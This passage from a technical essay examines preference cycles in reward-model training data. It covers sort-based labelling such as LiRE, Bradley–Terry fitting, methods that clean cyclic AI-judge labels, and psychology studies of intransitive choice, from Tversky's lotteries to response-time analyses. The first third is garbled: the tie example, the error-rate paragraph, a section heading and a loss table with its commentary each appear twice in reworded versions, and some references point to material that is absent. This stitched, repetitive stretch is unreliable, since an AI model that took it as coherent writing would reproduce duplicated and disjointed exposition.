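The guarantee about tiers is weak when a tier is large. Suppose an annotator ranks 100 items consistently, except that they prefer the worst item, number 100, to the best, number 1. Each item beats the next and the last beats the first, so all 100 belong to a single cyclic group and the guarantee doesn't constrain the result.

Usually the program doesn't compare item 1 with item 100, and the list comes out as 1 to 100 with one wrong label. But if those two items arrive first, item 100 beats item 1 and goes above it. With LiRE's choice of midpoints, no later item can reach item 100 without first being compared with item 1, and they all lose to item 1. Item 100 therefore stays on top and is wrongly labeled better than items 2 to 99, so one odd preference produces 98 wrong labels even though every direct answer was accurate.

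Ties can't dislodge an item that beats everything else outright, since nothing ties with it. They can do a lot of damage to an item that has never lost but sometimes ties. LiRE's simulated annotator, who calls two clips equal when their true rewards differ by less than 12.5, provides an example:

- Clips with rewards of 98, 110, 122 and 134 can all end up in one group, because each is within 12.5 of the next.
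- A new clip with a reward of 111 arrives, and the program compares it with the 98. The annotator prefers the new clip.
- The program puts the new clip above the whole group, and so labels 111 as better than 134.

The annotator would have chosen the 134 without hesitation. Their strict preferences contain no cycle, and they made no mistake.

Wrong answers are the more ordinary danger. If the best item arrives last in a set of 100, it has to win seven comparisons in a row to reach the top. With a 10% error rate on each, it does so 48% of the time. An error on the first comparison drops it to 51st place, just below the middle item, so the program labels it worse than fifty items. Real error rates on early comparisons are probably lower, because the middle item is usually much worse than the best. A single pass can't correct these errors, although LiRE's noise experiment suggests that training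 can tolerate a fair number of them.

### Would the reward model have lost the cycle anyway?

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't represent a preference cycle, whatever data it gets. Recording cycles may therefore seem unnecessary, since they will be lost during training anyway.

LiRE's simulated annotator, who calls two clips equal when their true rewards differ by less than 12.5, provides an example:

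- Clips with rewards of 98, 110, 122 and 134 can all end up in one group, because each is within 12.5 of the next.
- A new clip with a reward of 111 arrives, and the program compares it with the 98. The annotator prefers the new clip.
- The program puts the new clip above the whole group, and so labels 111 as better than 134.

The annotator would have chosen the 134 without hesitation. Their strict preferences contain no cycle, and they made no mistake.

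Wrong answers are the more common danger. If the best item arrives last in a set of 100, it has to win seven comparisons in a row to reach the top. With a 10% error rate on each, it has a 48% chance of doing so. A single error on the first comparison drops it to 51st place, just below the middle item, and the program then labels it worse than fifty items. Real error rates on early comparisons are probably lower, because the middle item is usually much worse than the best. A single pass can't correct these errors, although LiRE's noise experiment suggests that training can tolerate a fair number of them.

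### Would the reward model have lost the cycle anyway?

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't represent a cycle, whatever data it gets. Recording cycles may therefore not seem worth the expense.

A preference cycle can disappear from a reward model in two ways. If an annotator firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a Bradley–Terry model trained on all three answers learns equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If the model is trained on the sorted list A, B, C instead, the three resulting labels are consistent, and it can always reduce its loss by spreading the rewards further apart. Its final confidence depends on how long training runs and on any penalty for large rewards, not on how sure the annotator was. If training stops when neighbouring rewards are 2 apart, A's reward is 4 above C's, and the model predicts a 98% chance that the annotator prefers A to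 C, although the annotator prefers C.

| Training data | A over B | B over C | A over C | Average loss on the three real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three real answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Sorted list, gaps of 2 | 88% | 88% | 98% | 1.42 |
| Sorted list plus the real C–A answer | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0.74 |

Sorting replaces the conflict visible in this person's answers with false certainty, so by the training loss, the sorted version predicts their actual choices much worse than a coin toss does.

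Leaving out the inferred label doesn't help. If a scalar reward model trains only on the two direct answers, A over B and B over C, the score gaps still add up, and two gaps of 2 still give a 98% predicted probability that A is preferred to C. The inferred label only repeats what the model would already predict. Any intransitivity stays hidden because the annotator is never asked to compare A with C.

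The last row matters to anyone who adds check comparisons to a sort. The annotator has answered the C–A question, but the program has also kept its inferred label for A over C. The two labels only partly cancel because the rest of the data still favours A, and the model gives A a 70% chance against C. If the real answer replaces the inferred label, as it should, the model goes back to 50%.

A cycle can disappear into either equal rewards or a confident ranking. Suppose an annotator firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all three comparisons gives A, B and C equal rewards, as explained earlier. If it is trained on the sorted list A, B, C instead, its three labels are consistent, and it can always reduce its loss by spreading the rewards further apart. Its confidence then depends on how long training runs and on any penalty for large rewards, not on how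 sure the annotator was. If training stops when neighbouring rewards are 2 apart, A is 4 above C, and the model gives a 98% chance that the annotator will choose A over C, although the annotator firmly prefers C.

| Training data | A over B | B over C | A over C | Average loss on the three real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three real answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Sorted list, gaps of 2 | 88% | 88% | 98% | 1.42 |
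| Sorted list plus the real C–A answer | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0.74 |

Sorting replaces the conflict visible in this person's answers with false certainty. Measured by the training loss, the sorted version predicts their actual choices much worse than a coin toss does.

Leaving out the inferred label doesn't reveal an intransitive preference, because annotators still never compare A and C directly. A scalar reward model trained only on the two direct answers, A over B and B over C, adds the two reward gaps. If each gap is 2, it predicts a 98% chance that A is preferred to C, which agrees with the inferred label.

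The last row shows what can go wrong when someone adds check comparisons to a sort. The annotator has compared C with A and chosen C, but the program has also kept its inferred label for A over C. The two labels cancel out, and because the rest of the data still favours A, the model gives A a 70% chance against C. The annotator's answer should replace the inferred label, which brings the model back to 50%.

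No ranking of three items can agree with more than two of the three answers in a cycle, and the sorted model agrees with two. An evaluation that counts only correct predictions would score it at 67%, above the model that gives all three responses equal rewards. The size of the rewards starts to matter when a developer uses them to train a language model. A common training target multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward. If the three responses start out equally likely and the multiplier is exp(r), the sorted rewards produce A 87% of the time and C 2% of the time, while equal rewards leave each response at a third.

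The reply also overlooks something simpler. A scalar model can't represent a cycle, but it can still learn from the answers that form one. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and also A to C and B to D. All four responses are in one cyclic group, but A and B each win twice, while C and D each win once. If the responses arrive in the order D, A, B, C, binary insertion asks four questions and puts D on top:

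| Response | Wins in all six comparisons | Reward fitted to all six | Place in the sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.1 | 2nd |
| B | 2 | 1.1 | 3rd |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4th |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1st |

The two labels the program inferred, D over B and D over C, are both wrong. A reward model fitted to all six answers would have ranked D tied for last, which seems a much fairer summary.

Sorting saves hardly any comparisons for small sets like this one, and the large savings come only with long lists. Sorting four responses takes up to five comparisons, while comparing every pair takes six. With nine responses, the top of InstructGPT's range, the figures are 21 and 36.

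### When the fitted model still finds the winner

The pattern in that table is general. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models trained on data in which every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles. The paper proves that if one response wins all its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it the highest reward, and that if the labels are transitive, the fit recovers the whole order.

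The reason is that the fit ranks responses by their number of wins. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to the wins it really had:

Σ σ(r(i) − r(k)) = wins of i, summed over all other responses k.

Raising r(i) raises every term on the left, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. A Condorcet winner among n responses has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at least one loss. (Strictly, a response that never loses has no finite best reward, because the model can always lower its loss by raising that reward. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this without changing the order.)

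Counting wins also puts the Smith set first. If it has s members out of n items, each member wins at least n − s times, and an outsider wins at most n − s − 1 times. So with error-free answers, a sort and a full set of comparisons agree on the tiers, and both rank a Condorcet winner first. They differ inside the cyclic groups, where the full set ranks items by wins and the sort's ranking depends on the order in which the items arrived.

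Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works so well in practice, even though earlier results showed that it violates basic principles of voting theory. The theorem may not support so broad an explanation, because the "winner" is determined by the recorded labels and may not be the one most people prefer.

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if all five people label every pair, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, and a Bradley–Terry model puts red first. This order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's wins over all voters and all pairs.

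If each pair instead goes to just one of the five, chosen at random, as the theorem requires, red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. The theorem holds in every case, and the model still ranks red first more often than blue. A real reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If it treats similar prompts alike, it effectively pools many single labels, so it probably ranks by Borda count again.

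For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training only on the majority vote for each pair. Blue then has two wins and comes first. But this method counts a 51% majority as much as a unanimous one, and it takes several thousand votes to identify a 51% majority reliably. It's also debatable whether blue is the better answer here, since two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks red last.

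The theorem has two further limits. First, it assumes that the model can give each response any reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when rewards must be a linear function of a response's features, the fitted order can contradict a consistent set of majorities, even with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent this. Second, Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT to show that real projects collect several comparisons per prompt, but its annotators submitted rankings, so none of them could have recorded a cycle.

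### Recording cycles and then deleting them

Although sorting appears to lose information, several groups argue that most cycles are errors and that data is better without them. Some of these groups collect every comparison, find the cycles, and then decide what to remove, which a sort can't do.

*Voting with the Graph*, whose earlier version had the title *Taming the Judge*, cleans the judgements of AI models during training. The procedure has four steps:

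1. An AI judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, answering "better", "worse" or "tie".
2. The program builds an order. A response that beats all its rivals goes to the front, and one that loses to all of them goes to the back. If there is neither, the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses goes to the front. The program then repeats this with the remaining responses.
3. It deletes every answer that contradicts the order.
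4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the answers that are left.

With four responses per prompt, the judges produced at least one cycle in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and up to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A low cycle rate doesn't imply a good judge. When the researchers told one judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, its cycle rate fell from 6.7% to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 86% to 77%.

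The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 prompts, five times for each way of computing rewards. The scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, were as follows:

| Treatment of the judge's answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Win rates, no cleaning | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete random answers until no cycle remains | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse random answers until no cycle remains | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
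| HodgeRank: least-squares scores from all answers | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| The proposed cleaning | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Cleaning appears to add 1.3 points, but most of that may be noise or a side effect of how the methods handle ties. When a judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank's least-squares scores are wins minus losses, divided by the number of responses. The training method rescales rewards within each prompt, so these scores should give the same training signal as uncleaned win rates, except where the two treat ties differently. Yet the result in the HodgeRank row is 0.9 points higher than the result with uncleaned win rates. The gains on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, are more convincing. First-turn scores rose from 7.58 to 8.06 out of 10, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

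The paper attributes cycles mainly to random error, but tests this only in simulation. The simulated judge has a true ranking and gets each answer wrong 10% to 30% of the time. Of the deleted answers, 85% were errors, compared with 20% of answers overall. This is a good test of the deletion rule, but it can't show where real cycles come from, because the simulation produces cycles only through error.

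The simulations also used 8 to 12 responses, and with fewer the method has much less information to work with. In a lone cyclic triad, each preference conflicts with the other two in the same way, so the program has to delete one arbitrarily. The result is the kind of ranking that a sort would have produced, even though all three comparisons were collected. Uncleaned win rates would have given the three responses equal rewards. The researchers present such ties as a defect of win rates, which is reasonable if a true order exists but misleading otherwise. They acknowledge that responses can excel on different dimensions, and that their method may then delete valid preferences.

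In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead clean a judge's training data. They took responses from 14 language models to the prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and had Qwen2.5-Max compare every pair in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie. Within each cyclic group, they re-ranked the responses by number of wins, treating equal numbers as a tie, and discarded every judgement that disagreed with the new ranking. About 80% of the data remained. This is gentler than the rule in *Voting with the Graph* because a lone cyclic triad becomes a three-way tie, so the method discards the conflicting judgements without imposing an order.

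Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model as a judge, once on the raw data and once on the cleaned data. Cleaning reduced the judge's rate of "non-transitivity" from 64.3% to 50.5%. These figures are not comparable to the 5% to 8% above because they measure the share of responses that belong to any cyclic group. A single stray judgment can put a long list of responses into such a group, as with the 100 items earlier. Ties also count as links in both directions, so if the judge prefers A to B and rates both as tied with C, all three responses count as non-transitive, although there is no cycle of strict preferences.

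The drop in non-transitivity doesn't show whether the discarded judgements were errors, since a model trained on more consistent examples would be expected to become more consistent. The relevant measure is agreement with human evaluators, which rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The judge also ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so its cycles are unlikely to be random fluctuations that would average out over repeated trials. They could still be systematic mistakes.

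Both methods clean the judgements of AI models. Neither provides evidence about whether cycles in human answers are errors.

The third example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), involved people more. It started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, human annotators verified some labels, and language models labelled other pairs using similar human-verified ones as examples. The second stage was automatic, and language models judged a pair again only if its label didn't match the current reward model's preference. A further filter kept only labels that matched both the preference of a reward model trained purely on human-verified data and the verdict of at least one other judge.

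This procedure would remove cycles even though it doesn't look for them. Labels that all agree with one set of scalar rewards can't form a cycle, so at least one label in any cycle must fail the last filter. A reward model trained on such data will fit it well, but the good fit isn't evidence that people's original preferences were transitive.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. There is good evidence that many of the rejected labels were wrong. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed rejected labels and added them to the training data, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

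The checks that brought in new information helped most. Curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4, and annotators who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and tools for running code raised it by 3.2. Whether or not a label belongs to a cycle, it is wrong if it fails a fact check and should stay if it passes. Questions of taste have no such external check, so the nearest substitute is to ask the same person the same question again and see whether they still give the answer that completes the cycle.

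## How often one person's preferences cycle

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether individual people's preferences cycle by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Most of these studies use small lotteries with only two features, the prize and the chance of winning it, so researchers can control exactly how any two options differ. The best-known experiment is Tversky's, from 1969. Its main results come from eight people, and in 2024 researchers were still arguing about how many of them had cyclic preferences.

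### Tversky's five lotteries

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, describe the design and reanalyse the data. Tversky used these lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

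Tversky expected some people to follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. If the chances of winning two gambles differ by more than some threshold, these people choose the gamble with the better chance. Otherwise they choose the one with the larger prize.

Suppose the threshold is 2/24. The person prefers a to b and b to d, because the chances in those pairs differ by only 1/24 and 2/24, but prefers d to a, because their chances differ by 3/24. Five of the ten triads are cyclic, the most possible with five items. Each lottery beats two others and loses to two, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on all ten pairs would give all five lotteries equal rewards.

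A sort could easily miss this. If the lotteries arrive in the order a to e, binary insertion with LiRE's midpoints requires six comparisons, all between lotteries one or two steps apart. The person chooses the larger prize every time, so the sorted list is a, b, c, d, e. The program infers the other four labels and gets three wrong (a over d, a over e and b over e). Sorts tend to infer the labels for distant pairs, and under Tversky's rule those are the pairs on which the person switches to the other criterion.

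Tversky first tested 18 students. They chose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between a and e, with unrelated pairs mixed in, and afterwards played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Eight students mostly chose the lottery with the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing a and e. Tversky invited only these eight back, and they chose 20 times between each of the ten pairs over five weekly sessions.

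Five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, by Tversky's test. The choices of participant 1 show the pattern well:

| Steps apart | Pairs | How often participant 1 took the larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | a–c, b–d, c–e | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | a–d, b–e | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | a–e | 15% |

Tversky chose the eight people because they seemed likely to cycle, so five out of eight isn't a rate for people in general. The other ten never took the main test. If none of them would have cycled, the rate among all 18 would be 5 in 18, or 28%.

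### Five analyses of the same eight people

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, so it allows a region of choice rates. If a person's true rates lie on the edge of that region, sampling error will often push the observed rates outside it, and the usual reference distribution for Tversky's test is wrong in this case. With a corrected test, only one of Tversky's eight participants showed a significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction, and they counted 110 studies after 1985 that still reported Tversky's violations as established.

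Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities instead. Six of the eight participants violated at least one, but only participant 3 did so significantly. Participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05).

Participant 1's choices violated six of the triangle inequalities, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.34). The largest violation was for lotteries a, d and e, where the sum was 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15 and the limit is 1. With 20 answers per pair, sampling error in such a sum is typically about 0.16, so an excess of 0.15 is unremarkable.

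Later analyses found more violations. According to Ranyard and colleagues, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, to compare weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any choice rates. The comparison gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in six of the eight conditions. Ranyard and colleagues also reran the significance test with newer methods, which they consider more accurate than Iverson and Falmagne's, and found three violations.

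| Analysis | Violate weak stochastic transitivity | Violate the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 of 8 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | 1 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | not tested | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024, significance tests | 3 | 2 |

The last two numbers in the right-hand column of significance tests, 1 and 2, differ only in how the borderline participant is treated. Significance tests and Bayes factors can disagree because a significance test rejects transitivity only when the data would be unlikely if transitivity held, whereas a Bayes factor can favour a rival hypothesis even when transitivity remains possible. With 20 answers per pair, it can be true both that Participant 2's choices don't significantly violate weak stochastic transitivity (p = 0.10) and that the Bayes factor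 is about 33 to 1 against it.

### Volunteers whom nobody had screened

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates and no pretest. They used Tversky's lotteries at 2007 prices, a second cash set in which every lottery had the same average payout, and a third set with prizes such as 15 sandwiches or 40 film rentals. Each person answered every question 20 times, with unrelated lotteries in between, making 818 choices in all. Only one person significantly violated the triangle inequality, doing so in both cash sets but not in the third set.

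In simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of rates that break the triangle inequalities, the test detected the violation for 77% of the sets. That is reassuring, but some real cycles satisfy the inequalities, and the test would not detect those.

The replication also reports a raw count of cyclic triads for each complete pass through the ten pairs, which most of these papers don't. Averaged over the 18 people, 11% of triads were cyclic for Tversky's lotteries, 12% for the second cash set and 3% for the non-cash prizes. Error alone would produce 11% if people made mistakes on one question in eight. Someone who followed Tversky's rule perfectly, with the threshold at 2/24, would reach 50%. The highest share for any participant was 28%, about what coin tossing would give.

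Even so, one of the 18 participants looks a lot like the people Tversky selected. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) reports that participant 4 chose the larger prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in three comparisons of neighboring lotteries, but chose the better chance of winning 80% of the time when comparing the first lottery in that chain with the last. The four-lottery cycle appeared in 12 of 20 passes. If the answers were independent and each followed some transitive order, the cycle could appear in at most (3/4)⁴ = 32% of passes, and at that rate the probability of seeing it in 12 or more of 20 is 0.8%. However, there are five ways to pick four lotteries from five, which gives five chances to find such a cycle, so Birnbaum leaves open whether this one is real.

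It is doubtful that a person's repeated answers are independent. In 15 of the 18 people, two passes tended to agree less the further apart they were, as would happen if people's preferences drifted during the experiment. The significance tests in Regenwetter and colleagues assume no such drift. Tversky's original records can't be used to test independence, because only the choice rates survive in usable form, not the order or combination of answers.

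### A model that predicts who will cycle

The dispute so far is about whether transitivity can be rejected. Ranyard and colleagues instead ask whether a specific model with cycles describes people's choices better. In their version of what Tversky called an additive difference model, the person weighs the gain in prize against the loss in chance, and the balance shifts steadily as the lotteries get further apart:

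strength of preference for the larger prize = a₀ + a₁ × steps apart

The σ function from the Bradley–Terry model turns this strength into a probability. If the line crosses zero between one and four steps, the person prefers the larger prize for close pairs and the better chance for distant pairs (or the reverse), and some triads are cyclic.

For participant 1, the best-fitting line for the log-odds of taking the larger prize is 2.52 − 0.98 × steps, which predicts rates of 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% at one to four steps. The averages in the data are 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%, so two numbers summarise ten choice rates very well. A threshold model, the probabilistic version of Tversky's own rule, must stay flat and then drop, and its best fit is 74% for the first two distances and 33% for the other two. The sloping line fitted well and implied cycles for six of Tversky's eight participants, and it fitted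 significantly better than the threshold model for five of them.

So Tversky may have found real cycles but explained them wrongly. Birnbaum has separate evidence against the rule. He compares a lottery that pays $4.25 or $3.25 with one that pays $7.25 or $1.25. An estimated 95% of people prefer the first when both lotteries give a 5% chance of the larger prize, but only 7% do when both give a 95% chance. A rule that compares lotteries one feature at a time should ignore a chance that both lotteries share. The result also counts against additive difference models if they treat the two prizes and the chance as separate features, which is a good reason not to apply the sloping line beyond the lotteries it was built for.

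Ranyard and colleagues applied both models to Tversky's data and four replications. They report that a model with cycles was the best fit for 29% of 116 participants by significance tests, and had strong support from Bayes factors for 35%. But the 116 include 26 people whom Tversky and Henry Montgomery, who ran one of the replications, had screened out and never tested, and 13 whom they had selected because they seemed likely to cycle. Leaving out those two studies gives a more useful rate for ordinary volunteers:

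| Experiment | People | Best model violates weak stochastic transitivity | Best model violates the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 0–1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 29 | 9–11 | 6–8 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 11–16 | 5–11 |
| Total | 77 | 24–31 (31–40%) | 11–20 (14–26%) |

In each range, the lower number comes from significance tests and the higher one from Bayes factors. The right-hand column is the stronger evidence because varying orders of preference can't produce the violations it lists, though unequal error rates can.

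The comparison also somewhat favored the cyclic model. That model has two adjustable numbers and fits these particular lotteries closely, while the transitive models were mostly broad conditions that allow a huge range of choice rates, and Bayes factors favor precise predictions. A transitive model as specific as the sloping line, such as one fixed order with larger errors on some pairs, might have done better than the broad conditions did.

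What I.Q.-style tests would call reliability is harder to explain away.

People whose preferences cycle tend to cycle again when retested. In four of the studies, earlier or separate choices can be used to predict who will violate weak stochastic transitivity. Of the 29 people predicted to violate it, 19 or 20 fit a cyclic model best, depending on the method. Of the 31 people not predicted to violate it whose data are available, only 4 or 5 did. Sampling error alone wouldn't carry over from one set of choices to another in this way. The prediction failed in one study, the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, where it was right for only 2 of 6 people.

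### Asking twice within a session

Birnbaum's true-and-error method uses whole patterns of answers instead of choice rates. A person answers three questions, A–B, B–C and C–A, twice within a short session. Each round has eight possible patterns, so the two rounds together have 64. The model assumes that the person's real preferences stay fixed during the session, whether or not they are transitive, and that each question has its own error rate. It uses the frequencies of the 64 outcomes to estimate the three error rates and how often the person holds each of the eight possible preference patterns.

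The repetition is what separates cycles from mistakes. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the error rates for the three questions. The chance of seeing the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in both rounds is:

- (1−e₁)²(1−e₂)²(1−e₃)² for someone who really has that cycle
- (1−e₁)²(1−e₂)²e₃² for someone whose real order is A, B, C

A person with a transitive order over three options can easily produce a cycle once by mistake, but rarely the same cycle twice. If each choice has a 10% error rate, the person has a 53% chance of reporting their true order both times and a 0.7% chance of producing the same cycle both times. To test transitivity, researchers fit the model without restrictions, fit it again with the probabilities of both cyclic patterns set to zero, and check whether the second fit is significantly worse.

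Birnbaum reports a 2007 experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez in which 327 people chose twice between each pair of lotteries like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. With this method, an estimated 1% were truly intransitive on the triad analysed. Of the 183 most consistent people, 77% shared one transitive order and another 9% had the exact opposite order. The 31–40% above counts anyone with a cycle in any of ten triads, so the 1% isn't directly comparable, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

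Other lotteries produced more cycles. In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna published a set of lotteries that work like nontransitive dice. Each has three equally likely prizes, for example:

| Lottery | Prizes in pounds |
|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

If two people each play a different one of three lotteries, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 such sets of three lotteries and asked every question twice. They found some cycles in this direction but more in the opposite one.

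The original analysis had relied on choice rates and the two standard conditions, so Birnbaum reanalysed the data in 2020 with the true-and-error method. According to Birnbaum's later summary, an estimated 11% of preference patterns were cycles of the predicted kind and about 18% were cycles of the opposite kind, with significant evidence of cycles in 4 of the 11 triads. It is rare for a critic's own method to confirm such cycles. Butler replied the same year, and the two agreed that the lotteries had produced systematic violations of transitivity, though they still differed over the analysis and explanation.

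How strongly people weigh large differences between prizes may explain the opposite cycles. Someone who gives these differences extra weight, perhaps from fear of regret, can prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Birnbaum shows that a single model can produce either cycle, or several transitive orders, depending on that weight.

Birnbaum then ran the follow-up mentioned earlier, in which 7 of 22 people had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Each person answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The stability results may matter even more for sorting protocols. Fourteen of the 22 people changed their real preferences, and for 21 of them, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. A protocol that builds one long list over several days may therefore run into the same problem as SeqRank with the dissertation adviser.

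### Using response times to separate preference from noise

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses a different clue, the time people take to choose. When someone values two options almost equally, they make more mistakes and take longer to decide. Cycles that come from noise should therefore usually include at least one slow choice.

They tested this on two existing sets of lottery choices, one from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro and the other from Kalenscher and colleagues. For each participant, they called a pair fast if the average response time for it was below that person's median. They then counted violations of weak stochastic transitivity across all potential cycles, including those of more than three lotteries. In the first dataset, people violated it on 20.56% of potential cycles, and in 54.38% of those violations every pair was fast.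 In the second, the figures were 15.42% and 90.25%.

These shares are suggestive, but they need to be compared with the shares for transitive chains. If most transitive chains in the second dataset also consisted entirely of fast choices, 90% would be unremarkable. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat this check only as an illustration, and their main method is much stricter.

It works on one pair at a time. Take any deadline, such as one second, and count only the answers that a person gave before it. If A leads B at every possible deadline, the method concludes that the person prefers A. In symbols, with F(A,B)(t) as the proportion of A choices made within time t, the condition is:

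p(A,B) × F(A,B)(t) ≥ p(B,A) × F(B,A)(t), for every t

This follows under the assumption that people choose faster when their feelings at that moment are stronger. If A leads at every deadline, then at every level of strength, the person feels that strongly in favour of A at least as often as in favour of B. The person's average feeling across all levels must therefore favour A or be neutral. This holds for any pattern of noise, even a lopsided one, as long as the noise averages zero.

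The method also handles people whose order of preference varies. If the value someone places on each option changes from day to day but is definite on any given day, the average difference between A and C still equals the average difference between A and B plus that between B and C, so these averages can't form a cycle.

Two participants from the second dataset show how the method sorts cases. Participant 26 chose round a circle at rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but on one of the three pairs the lead changed hands at some deadlines, so the result is inconclusive. Participant 27 did so at 65%, 90% and 60%, with the same option ahead at every deadline on all three pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a revealed violation of transitivity. The full results were:

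| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Times each person saw each pair | 48 | 20 |
| Potential cycles | 95 | 306 |
| Choices for which the method reveals a preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Potential cycles with every preference revealed | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those that violate transitivity | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that the method confirms | 19.24% | 39.58% |

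The stricter method confirms far fewer violations than the count of fast choices suggested, 19% instead of 54% in one dataset and 40% instead of 90% in the other. Confirmed cycles work out to roughly 4% of all potential cycles in the first dataset and 6–8% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because some of the inconclusive cases may also be real cycles.

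The researchers also describe the evidence as conclusive, which seems too strong. The theorem applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, but they have only a sample of each. Their procedure checks which option leads in the estimated curves and doesn't allow for sampling error. Participant 27's last preference rests on 12 choices out of 20, and a quarter of the time, someone with no preference would choose a given option at least 12 times out of 20. The first dataset adds to this worry because all 60 participants had at least some revealed violations, whereas Birnbaum's significance tests found cycles in only about a third of people, even with lotteries chosen to provoke them.

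The percentages also aren't rates of cyclic triads. Five lotteries contain only ten triads, so the 306 potential cycles in the second dataset overlap heavily, and one unusual preference can create many violations.

Different methods give considerably different counts even for these 30 people. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis in which models with cycles best described 7 of them, and a 2020 analysis in which such a model fit 14 well. The analysis by Ranyard and colleagues gives 11 or 16. The methods may also be finding different cycles. In a typical chain from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone repeatedly gives up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gives up a lot of that chance to get the money back. This reverses Tversky's pattern, yet all the cycles that the sloping-line model describes, in five datasets including this one, run in Tversky's direction.

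### From lotteries to responses

Some people do seem to have cyclic preferences, at least part of the time, but they appear to be a minority even when researchers choose the options to bring cycles out. The best estimates for unscreened volunteers range from almost nobody to about a third, and much of that variation comes from the choice of lotteries and statistical method.

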